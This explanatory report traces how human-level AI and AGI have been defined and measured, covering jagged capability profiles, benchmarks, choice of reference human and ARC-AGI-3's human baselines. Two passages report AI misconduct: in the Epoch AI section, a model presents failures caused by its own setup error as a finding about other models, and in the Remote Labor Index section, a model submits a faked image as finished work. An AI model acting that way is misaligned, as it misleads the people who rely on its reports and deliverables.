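# Human-level AI as a milestone: how it is defined and measured when machines already exceed people in some abilities

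## What "human-level AI" means and where the idea came from

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do approximately everything a person can do. The research group AI Impacts (2014), which surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, uses nearly the same definition. Most forecasts of advanced AI estimate when human-level AI, or something close to it, will arrive, either as a year or as a probability by some year. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with broad rather than narrow ability. Writers usually define AGI by comparison with people too, and many treat the two terms as synonyms. Superintelligence, which most accounts place after human-level AI, is AI far more capable than people, or than groups of experts, in nearly all domains.

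The definition of human-level AI is less simple than it sounds, because people differ enormously in what they can do and computers have always been better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The computers of 1950 could already add faster and more accurately than anyone alive, but they could do almost nothing else that people do.

### From the imitation game to the employment test

People were the standard for machine intelligence before there was a field called artificial intelligence. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) judged the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator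 goes wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

In Turing's imitation game, a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by adding slowly and badly, while a machine pretending to be a man has to make deliberate mistakes. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low, presumably on purpose. Turing considered the objection that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would lose the game. He called the objection "a very strong one" but set it aside because nobody need worry about it if some machine does play the game well. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, made a similar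 point in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) when he called the test one-sided. He argued that a machine that passes should count as intelligent, but that a machine could be intelligent and still know too little about people to imitate one.

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, another early leader of the field, proposed judging machines by the work they can do rather than by their resemblance to people. To pass his "employment test", programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress. The Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces Nilsson's sample from an American list of job classifications, which includes dishwasher, roofer's helper, paralegal, geographer and marriage counselor. When colleagues objected that the test was far too difficult, Nilsson asked what they thought human-level AI meant, given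 that humans do all of those jobs. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, notes that Nilsson required only that machines be able to automate the jobs, whether or not anyone uses them to do so, since many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips did.

The employment test removes the need to fake arithmetic, because a machine can do a job by any method that works and as well as it is able. But it also changes the standard, still called "human-level", from the abilities of one person to those of an entire workforce. MIRI conceded that a battery of vocational exams, one for each job, would be a bit unfair for this reason, since probably no single person could pass a long list of them.

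### AGI as the opposite of narrow AI

By the late 1990s McCarthy was using "human-level AI" as a settled term and complaining that the goal was neglected. In the lecture *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy argued that slow progress had led many people to redefine AI, sometimes by leaving to humans the parts of a task that a human-level program ought to do itself. The term AGI grew out of much the same discontent, though its first known appearance was in a paper about nanotechnology and war.

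Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can take a human's place in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations. They need not be conscious or work like a brain, as long as they can do things like run a mine, pilot an airplane or plan a battle. Gubrud already doubted that AI would stop at human level. A machine that reproduced human intelligence would never tire, would have immediate access to databases and fast calculation, and could be copied as many times as factories allowed, without twenty years of schooling for each copy. A machine that matched people in intelligence would therefore probably surpass them. Gubrud thought it even more likely that AI would develop through unexpected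 forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

The term spread from a different source. A few years later, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities and had no title they liked; "Real AI" seemed too controversial. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001 (Goertzel remembers "2002 or so") and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. The definition it quotes from the book, which does not mention people, describes systems that have some self-understanding and self-control, can solve varied problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems they knew nothing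 about when they were created.

The book's editors wanted a contrast with narrow AI, which does one thing. The stock example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) points out that Deep Blue could not apply that skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming. How broad a system is differs from how strong it is. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told George Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a magazine article from September 2026, the month OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived or was about to. Even so, the ideas of breadth and human level merged. In 2013, MIRI used "AGI" and "human-level AI" to mean the same thing, and a Google vice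 president told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence.

### Why forecasters wanted one milestone

In 2013 there was a decent case for not defining AGI precisely. It still seemed several decades away to MIRI, and a rough idea of the target is good enough for most forecasts that far ahead. MIRI leaned toward Nilsson's employment test, thought it "will do for now", and expected to pick a new definition within twenty years as AGI drew nearer. Human level was also easy to picture, since people can imagine a machine that does what a person does without any technical vocabulary.

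Above all, people expected human-level AI to change a great deal. Gubrud foresaw that the world economy would no longer be organized around wage labor, and that there would be an arms race in which the war machine runs itself and always follows orders. Companies that build AI also expect a turning point, but they are more optimistic about it. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, they describe AGI as the stage at which computer systems can replace human workers and speed up society's progress.

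A single date could then mark both the economic upheaval and the danger, but only if the same machine causes both. AI Impacts noticed early that it might not. The term "human-level" is used for two kinds of AI. One can reproduce a human, however much it costs, and is relevant to how people will react to such a machine and whether it might take resources illicitly and cause destruction. The other costs no more than the person it replaces, and is the one that matters for the labor market and economic growth.

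### The assumption of a single scale

A single milestone makes sense if machine ability is one quantity that rises from the level of an animal to that of a child and then an adult. People rarely stated this assumption so plainly, but it shows in how they planned and in what they inferred from partial success.

Turing proposed building a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it into an adult one. He also ranked minds by how many further ideas each new idea sets off in them, with animals at the bottom, most people higher up, and a small proportion of people above a critical point where one idea grows into a whole theory. Sixty years later, Adams and colleagues based their roadmap to AGI on human development from birth to adulthood, and placed proposed tests along it by how much development each requires. They did this even though they allowed for several routes to AGI and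 knew that psychologists had come to see intelligence as many-sided.

Chess prompted bold versions of this inference. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote, in a passage that MIRI quotes, that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good still thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machines that surpass human intelligence very near. Both claims would follow if abilities came together in machines as they do in people, where a gift for chess comes with language, common sense and the rest of an adult mind. Newell and colleagues did allow that there might be a trick to chess, a device as different from human methods as the wheel is from the leg, but they saw no such device in prospect. Deep Blue turned out to use methods of roughly that kind.

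How much the definition of human-level AI matters depends on whether ability is a single quantity. For each task that people can do, consider the date on which machines first match people at it. AI meets a strict definition, human level at every task, on the latest of these dates. It meets a looser one, human level at half of all tasks, on the median date. If ability is one quantity, and an adult has enough of it for everything adults do, the dates fall close together. The two definitions then differ by a few years at most, which a forecaster looking decades ahead can ignore. If the dates lie half a century apart, the choice of definition largely determines the forecast.

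If human-level AI means a machine at least as good as people at every mental skill, then by the time machines match people at the last skill, they will have had decades to improve at the ones they matched first. AI Impacts concluded that such a machine would in practice be much better than people at many skills, and might look "very super-human". The consequences that people predict for human-level AI may therefore begin before any machine meets the definition.

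### Four choices in every definition

Anyone who defines human-level AI has to settle four things, or else leave them for the reader to fill in.

- The reference human is the person or group whose performance sets the bar. It might be the median adult, an expert in the task at hand, or the best person alive.
- The task set is what the machine has to match. For Turing it was whatever a person can show through typed messages. For Nilsson it was paid work, dishwashing included.
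- The combination rule turns results on many abilities into one verdict, such as "at least human on all" or "human on average".
- The conditions are the speed, cost and tools that the comparison allows. An AI that reproduces a person's behavior for ten billion dollars a year, to take an example from AI Impacts, is human-level under some conditions and useless under others.

According to AI Impacts, the 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were also told to disregard any aspect of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

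The definition compares machines with "human workers", which suggests people who do the task for a living, a different group for each task. It doesn't specify whether a machine has to beat the typical worker or the best one. The comparison covers "every task", excluding the advantages of simply being human, and the wording doesn't exempt physical work. "Every" sets the strictest possible standard, because HLMI has not arrived if people remain better or cheaper at even one task. The machines must work unaided and cost less than people, but they only have to be possible, so HLMI can arrive even if nobody buys them. The definition doesn't mention speed, which matters only to the extent that slow work costs more.

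Small changes to these terms can allow quite different machines to qualify. AI Impacts imagines an AI that replaces every hairdresser, giving slightly worse haircuts at a far lower price. This AI would not meet the definition of HLMI, which requires machines to be better as well as cheaper, even if every human hairdresser were out of work. It would meet a definition based on what customers choose.

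In 2007, McCarthy wrote that computer programs had some abilities that children do not normally develop until their teens, but lacked some that two-year-olds have. Such a profile, far above people in some abilities and below them in others, is now usually called "jagged", a word Burnell and colleagues apply to AI capabilities in general. The four choices would hardly matter if abilities lay on a single scale, but when the profile is jagged, each can move the date of human-level AI a long way or put it in the past. What happens to the milestone when abilities do not rise together, and whether any definition that uses people as its measure can stay stable as machines grow less like them, depend first on how jagged the profile is.

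## Where AI exceeds people and where it falls short

In November 2026 a mathematician working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved since 1859. That month, AI's best published success rate on a set of ordinary freelance projects, each taking a professional a day or two, was 41%. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, coined the term "jagged intelligence" for this unevenness in 2024. He contrasted it with the human brain, in which knowledge and problem-solving skills are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood (Metz, 2026, *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*).

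### Abilities in which machines are ahead

Machines have exceeded people longest in arithmetic and board games. An ordinary laptop does billions of additions a second, while the witness in Turing's imitation game took about 30 seconds to do one. The strongest chess programs have ratings above 3,500, and the highest rating a person has reached is 2,882. The size of this gap is approximate because people and programs are rated in separate pools.

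Language models also exceed people in speed and recall. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, writes 103 tokens a second, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, so the model writes about 4,600 words a minute, compared with about 80 for a good typist. In recall, most people can repeat back about seven digits. One test for models hides eight nearly identical requests in a very long conversation and has the model reproduce the reply to one of them. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on conversations of up to a million, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

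Models also know more than any one person. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a search engine, and Astra gets 96.0% of them right. Graduate students with access to Google score roughly 70% on such questions inside their own field and 34% outside it, according to figures 4o4-ai takes from the business professor Ethan Mollick. The 34% is the better comparison for breadth, since hardly anyone has a graduate education in physics, chemistry and biology at once. Models know more languages than any human, too, as the writer Benjamin Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?*.

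AI models are much better at recalling facts than at recognizing what they don't know, a combination that would be odd in a person. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second among all models for factual accuracy. It also gives the model a hallucination rate of 59%, which measures how readily a model guesses when it does not know the answer.

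Research mathematics is the newest and most surprising area in which AI exceeds people. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in about six weeks with Claude. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that the proof first appeared as roughly 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs of a 1979 conjecture that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, differ.

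A smaller result allows a more direct comparison with people. Mathematicians have long tried to show that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other, and to make that distance as small as possible. The record stood at 246 for more than a decade, until Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240. With Astra's help, the bound is now 186. Human mathematicians took part in some of this work, so the results don't show what a model would have done alone, but no mathematician had achieved them without AI.

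### One model on four tests

GPT-6 Astra's results are as uneven as the field's. The table compares four of its scores with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems with definite answers | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Carry out long workflows across several desktop programs | 65.7% | 72.6% |
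| Agents' Last Exam | Complete long professional tasks that industry experts designed | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Carry out business workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% |

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) requires a model to create a finished product by carrying information from one application to the next while documents and records change along the way. Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task. Its 72.6% score includes partial credit for unfinished work and covers only a subset of tasks that need no internet connection. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) has more than a thousand tasks in 55 fields, developed with over 250 experts, and covers only non-physical work. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the average rate of complete success on its hardest tier was below 1%. That figure and Astra's 59.3% probably measure different things, so they don't show a sixtyfold improvement over the summer.

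Newer models have raised the two lowest scores. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam. That gain would put it at about 64.5%. On AutomationBench, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 53.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 51.4%, according to an Anthropic table that Vonk (2026) discusses in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*.

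The four percentages don't show how far Astra is from human level, because OpenAI compares it with rival models and gives no human score for any of the four tests. On an older, easier version of OSWorld, people scored 72.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%, according to gentic.news. It is a coincidence that the human score there is so close to Astra's 72.6% on the new version. The experts behind Agents' Last Exam could presumably finish most tasks in their own line of work, while very few mathematicians could solve most of FrontierMath Tier 4. Measured against people, the gap between Astra's strongest and weakest abilities is therefore probably wider than the 56 points between its best and worst scores.

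### Abilities in which people are ahead, or the picture is mixed

AI models fall short of people at lasting learning. A new employee keeps improving for years. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, but ordinary use doesn't change them. Anything the model learns on the job has to fit in its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, which is a million tokens for Fable 5.2. Early in 2026, Todd put the limit on learning from experience at about a week's worth of context.

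OpenAI's coding tool now lets Astra keep notes when its context window fills up and search through earlier windows. This helps with long projects, but the notes don't change the model's weights, so they give it a record to consult rather than a new skill. Researchers have only begun to measure the difference. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives a model a series of professional assignments in which experience from earlier ones can help with later ones.

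Models have improved quickly at some visual tasks. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests finding the right button or menu in a screenshot, Astra scored 92.7%, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of transcribing printed string quartets, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Not long before, in early 2026, models still often failed at simple web navigation and could not pilot a drone, according to Todd. The newer gains are in reading screens and sheet music, which consist largely of fixed symbols, so they are weaker evidence about how well a model would find its way through a room.

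**Long and loosely specified office work.** The research institute Epoch AI tried to hand its own work to AI and graded the results by the standard it applies to its staff. A score of 100% would mean the institute could safely automate the task. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that calls for judgment. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

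Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failure because a human employee who submitted any of these results would have had to revise them. They also dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 now does it acceptably most of the time, so the average somewhat understates how much of the institute's work AI can do. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the next round, including those two, met the employee standard.

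The Remote Labor Index gives a broader view, using 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and audio production. The median project took a human 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare each result with a professional's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. By November, Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% in a test Anthropic ran itself. Part of the earlier rise came from better software around the models and bigger budgets. Even so, the increase over thirteen months is steep. The human figure is in effect 100%, because a paid freelancer had completed every project.

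**Physical skill.** Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued for years that AI compares worst with people at physical tasks. A ten-year-old can clear the dinner table and load the dishwasher without special training, and a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Language models can already pass the bar exam, but LeCun asks where the robot is that can do those chores or learn to drive as quickly.

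Waymo's driverless taxis have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, although they needed vastly more than 20 hours of practice, so driving is no longer a clear example of AI falling short of people. Household work still is, and the measured progress in robotics is on simpler tasks. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, up from its predecessor's 27.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on a set of basic robotics tasks from Artificial Analysis, which is now adding harder ones. Neither test has a human score, but most adults would presumably find the basic tasks trivial.

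The profile of AI's abilities also has gaps. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reviewed the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed over the decades and noted that nobody had directly evaluated GPT-6 Astra on some of the abilities those tests cover.

### Why the profile is jagged

Hardware is part of the explanation. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip goes through billions of cycles. People also forget, and each person has to learn things separately. Computers store information exactly and copy it without loss, so every copy of a model has everything the original gained in training.

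An adult who reads 240 words a minute needs about 21 hours to finish a novel of 300,000 words, a little shorter than *Middlemarch*. For a model, the book is about 400,000 tokens, which fits easily into Fable 5.2's context window. At 5,000 tokens a second, a plausible rate, the model would read it in 80 seconds, more than 900 times as fast as the person. At Anthropic's listed price, this would cost $3.20. The model can read much faster than it writes because the whole text is available from the start, so the chips can process thousands of tokens at once. When it writes, it must produce one token at a time, because each depends on those before it. At its writing speed of 103 tokens a second, the model would take about 65 minutes to read the book.

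A month after reading a book, a person has forgotten most of the sentences but still knows the story, and may think a little differently because of it. An AI model that has read the same book retains nothing from it in a new session unless someone supplies the book again or the software kept notes.

Language models get their breadth of knowledge from training, when the text they learn from changes their weights. A current training set contains, by a conservative estimate, ten trillion tokens, which would take a person almost 180,000 years to read at eight hours a day. Metz points out, though, that the internet records what people do in the digital world and has comparatively little on what happens in the physical one. For example, people rarely write down how hard to grip a wet plate. LeCun argues that by the age of four, a child has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the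 largest language models get from text.

Developers then train models further by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a computer can check the result, for example by verifying a proof or running tests on code. "With coding, it is much easier to use a feedback loop," the economist Joshua Gans told Metz. OpenAI's internal tests fit this account, though two examples are weak evidence. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.9% on database migration, where mistakes are fairly easy to detect, up from 42.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On design tasks, which depend more on taste, the score rose from 47.4% to 50.0%.

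The Remote Labor Index shows how hard the remaining work is to check. When AI reviewers replaced the human ones in a trial, they overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. On one 3D modeling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a faked image of the finished object, which could be discovered only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. Using such reviewers to train an AI would reward it for faking work.

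Automatic checking does not fully explain which tasks AI does well, because the tasks in Agents' Last Exam also have verifiable outcomes and models are far from mastering them. These tasks are long, and one early mistake can spoil everything after it. People also rarely write down the many small decisions involved, so models have less to learn from.

### Whether the gaps will close

"The valleys in the technology are closing," the economist Alex Imas told Metz in the spring of 2026, and events since then have mostly supported him. Many weaknesses that Karpathy and others pointed out in 2024 had already gone. Leading systems that spring could not master any of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, a test built around unfamiliar games, but by September GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved it. In early 2026, Todd listed managing any project longer than a couple of days among the things AI did worse than almost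 anyone. In November, Vonk reports, Anthropic described a project in which an engineer started with nothing and over a thousand copies of Fable 5.2 produced an operating system in eight days. Software is the most favorable case, though, so this success is weak evidence about Todd's own example, organizing a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

Others believe that the gaps come from the way these systems learn, so closing one does little for the rest. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, said in 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "a very fundamental thing". Building on that remark, The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that people learn by acting on the world and caring about the results, while a language model learns by predicting text, and that its strange errors show that any picture of the world it has is unlike ours. In one of the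 essay's examples, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to word problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, and several models did much worse than on the plain versions. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI-3, told Metz that AI has "a lot of different skills" rather than general intelligence. LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning made the strongest claim, writing in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence.

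Some parts of the structural argument have held up better than others. The models that failed the kiwi problems date from 2025 or earlier, and Chollet was speaking five months before Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3. LeCun and Browning's claim is hard to test now, because current models also train on images and learn from trial and error. But closing known gaps doesn't refute Sutskever. If developers close each gap by training on more tasks of the same kind, models can still struggle with the next unfamiliar task. Models can also get worse at one ability while improving at another. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released alongside GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 14 points below its predecessor on questions about existing code, because it was more likely to leave out key facts.

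Performance on work that nobody has trained for and nobody can grade automatically would help settle whether the gaps are closing or structural. The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring this, since its projects are varied and people judge the results, and the rapid rise in scores favors the view that the gaps are closing. Lasting learning is a better case for the structural view, because a model whose weights stay fixed will not retain what it learns, however much training it has had on particular tasks. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", in November 2026. Under the second label, a system can count as general while it still has gaps.

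## Which person AI is compared with

Graduate students score about twice as high on GPQA-style science questions in their own field as on those outside it. A model that scored halfway between would be below human level compared with students working in their own field, and above it compared with the same students working outside it.

The lowest possible standard for human-level AI is to match at least one person, however limited their abilities. Progressively higher standards are to match the median adult, the well-educated adult, an expert in the task, and the best person alive. The highest is to match humanity combined, which can do things no individual can, such as design and build an airliner.

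The people AI might be compared with differ greatly in how rare their abilities are. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) rates test questions by the share of the world's population that would get them right. In the simplest version of its scale, each level up means that a tenth as many people would succeed. A task that half of all people can do is at 0.3, one that one person in a thousand can do is at 3, and one that only one person alive can do is at about 9.9. Someone who outperforms 99.9% of humanity is therefore less than a third of the way from the median person to the best one. Because the scale measures rarity, the best person in a field may be well above the hundredth best on it while being only slightly better at the task.

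Some definitions require AI to surpass the best person. Todd lists the milestones of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For superintelligence, the AI must surpass the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. This definition therefore compares AI with both the best humans and the median professional.

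### Skilled adults and educated adults

Google DeepMind has proposed two ways to choose the person AI is compared with. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) contains the first. It replaces the single milestone with five levels of performance, above a level 0 for software that isn't AI.

| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system at this level |
|---|---|---|
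| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a grammar checker |
| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, a chess program |

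A general system earns a level by reaching it on most non-physical tasks. In September 2023, the paper rated ChatGPT as Emerging because it was Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays, but not at most.

The percentiles above level 1 refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. English writing, for example, is measured against people who are literate and fluent in English. The reference human therefore changes with the task, as in Nilsson's employment test. A Competent AGI has to match the median translator at translation and the median programmer at programming. The percentiles also depend on who counts as having a skill. The median chess player is a casual one if everyone who knows the rules counts, whereas the median tournament player would beat nearly all of those people.

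In 2026, Burnell and colleagues, who include three of the 2023 paper's authors, proposed a fixed group instead. Their protocol has three steps:

1. Test the AI on a broad range of tasks covering ten cognitive faculties, such as reasoning, memory and social cognition. The tasks should be ones it has not seen before.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, response format and tools.
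3. For each faculty, calculate what percentage of the sample the AI outperforms. The ten percentages form its cognitive profile.

Burnell and colleagues say the sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education (finishing high school in the United States). They want to sample widely, but also want the results to be relevant to real-world situations, which require knowledge that people usually acquire by adulthood and through schooling.

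Comparing AI with educated adults instead of skilled adults lowers the bar for specialized skills. Most people who finished high school can't program, so an AI that writes poor code would outperform most of them at coding but could still be far below the median programmer. The choice of group matters little for abilities that nearly every adult has, like following a conversation.

The protocol is also less informative about the top of the human range. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile as a high mark because the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is hard to quantify. In a sample of 1,000 people, the 99th percentile is roughly the tenth-best person. The sample will almost certainly not include the world's leading mathematicians. Burnell and colleagues say that even a result at the 99th percentile would need further scrutiny.

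### How "anything a human can do" becomes the best person in every field

Many definitions don't name a reference human and instead require the AI to do "anything a human can do". If that means matching whatever any human can do, the standard for each task is the best person at that task. Some human can prove new theorems in number theory, and some human, usually a different one, can perform at a concert hall. The AI would have to match the best in the world at everything, which no person has ever come close to doing. The requirement sounds modest because the phrase brings to mind one ordinary human.

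Definitions of human-level AI can leave readers to choose between very different standards. Neither Shane Legg's definition of AGI nor the one in OpenAI's charter includes a percentile, so Morris and colleagues had to choose one when they placed these definitions on their levels. They matched Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, with Competent, the 50th percentile. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which they thought was a better match for Exceptional, the 99th percentile.

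Critics of the strict reading argue that it makes "human-level" and "general intelligence" misnomers. People are the standard example of general intelligence, so a definition that almost every person fails must describe something else. Critics also argue that the strict reading misleads the public, who may hear that AI is far from human level without realizing that, by the same definition, they are too.

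Todd replies that beating a random person isn't very interesting: "We don't hire randomly selected humans to do most jobs". Employers hire specialists, so an AI has to compete with specialists to replace workers. Others add that the discoveries people hope for from AGI, and the dangers they fear, depend on abilities most people lack.

I. J. Good and others expected machines to transform the world because they would do what the ablest people do, so the second reply has historical precedent. But Todd's argument supports a lower bar than the best person alive. Most employed specialists are ordinary members of their profession, and a firm that needs a paralegal doesn't search for the world's best. The natural reference for questions about jobs is therefore the typical specialist, roughly the Competent level. The critics are right that an ordinary person is enough when the question is whether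 a machine has the kind of flexible intelligence that people have.

A compromise is to compare AI with an ordinary person who has had some training in the task. Most people worldwide can't play chess, but most could learn to play passably in a month. By this standard, AI must match the ability to learn, which people have in common, rather than existing skill. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation has built its tests around a similar idea.

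### The people behind ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Read strictly, this definition again compares AI with the best learner in every field. But the foundation's test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), compares AI with members of the public.

The test has 135 small games, of which 25 are public. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so players can rely only on basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

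If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the AI's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)², with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. An AI that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

For its human study, the foundation brought people to a testing center in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, while the technical paper reports 486. Each received about $130, plus $5 for every game they solved. They had one attempt at each game and had never seen it before. Testers asked them to wrap up a game after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. People and AI received the same information, and the foundation didn't tell participants that the study was related to AI.

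ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games in its test. About ten people tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. It revised or dropped the others. Participants tried 414 candidates, about three times as many games as the final test contains. The 100% therefore results from how the foundation chose the games, which it did before testing any AI on the final set. It doesn't mean that every participant, or even a typical one, solved all the games.

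The rule can let through games that most people would fail. If one person in ten can solve a game, there is about a 26% chance that at least two of ten randomly chosen testers will solve it.

In ARC Prize's table for the 25 public games, ordinary participants succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%. One game accounts for 54 of the attempts, but weighting every game equally raises the rate only to 45%. All ten people who tried the easiest game solved it. Two games had only two solvers each, out of 14 and 12 attempts. In 15 games, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, so the median participant in each of those games failed. The private games, which determine the official scores, are harder for both people and AI.

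However, 42% probably understates what these people could have done. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, far below the time limit, which suggests that many participants gave up early. Moving on was reasonable for someone who had 90 minutes and earned a fixed fee plus $5 for each solution. Some participants skipped through the games with so little effort that the foundation excluded their sessions.

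The previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, had the same gap between "solvable" and "usually solved". All of its tasks were solvable by people, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculated from the published results that the average participant solved at most 53% of them.

momom2, another LessWrong user, called the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", that is, choosing the analysis to get the desired result. The accusation is too strong, because the foundation published its selection rule and had a good reason for it: a game that nobody can solve tells us nothing about whether AI learns like a person. But the two percentages do measure different things. The 100% is the share of games that at least two people in a group solved. The AI figure is one system's average efficiency, with a heavy penalty for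 extra moves.

### From the second-best player to the median one

The baseline was strict at first. When the test came out in March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the human standard was the performance of the second-best of ten first-time players. The foundation had excluded the best player to avoid basing the standard on an outlier.

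In April ARC Prize changed the standard to the median player on each level, saying that luck had too much influence on the old one. In at least one game, players couldn't know the shortest route at the start, and one unlucky early choice could put the best action count out of reach. A lucky player could therefore set a standard that reasoning alone couldn't reliably meet. The foundation also raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%, because a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could still score below 100% overall.

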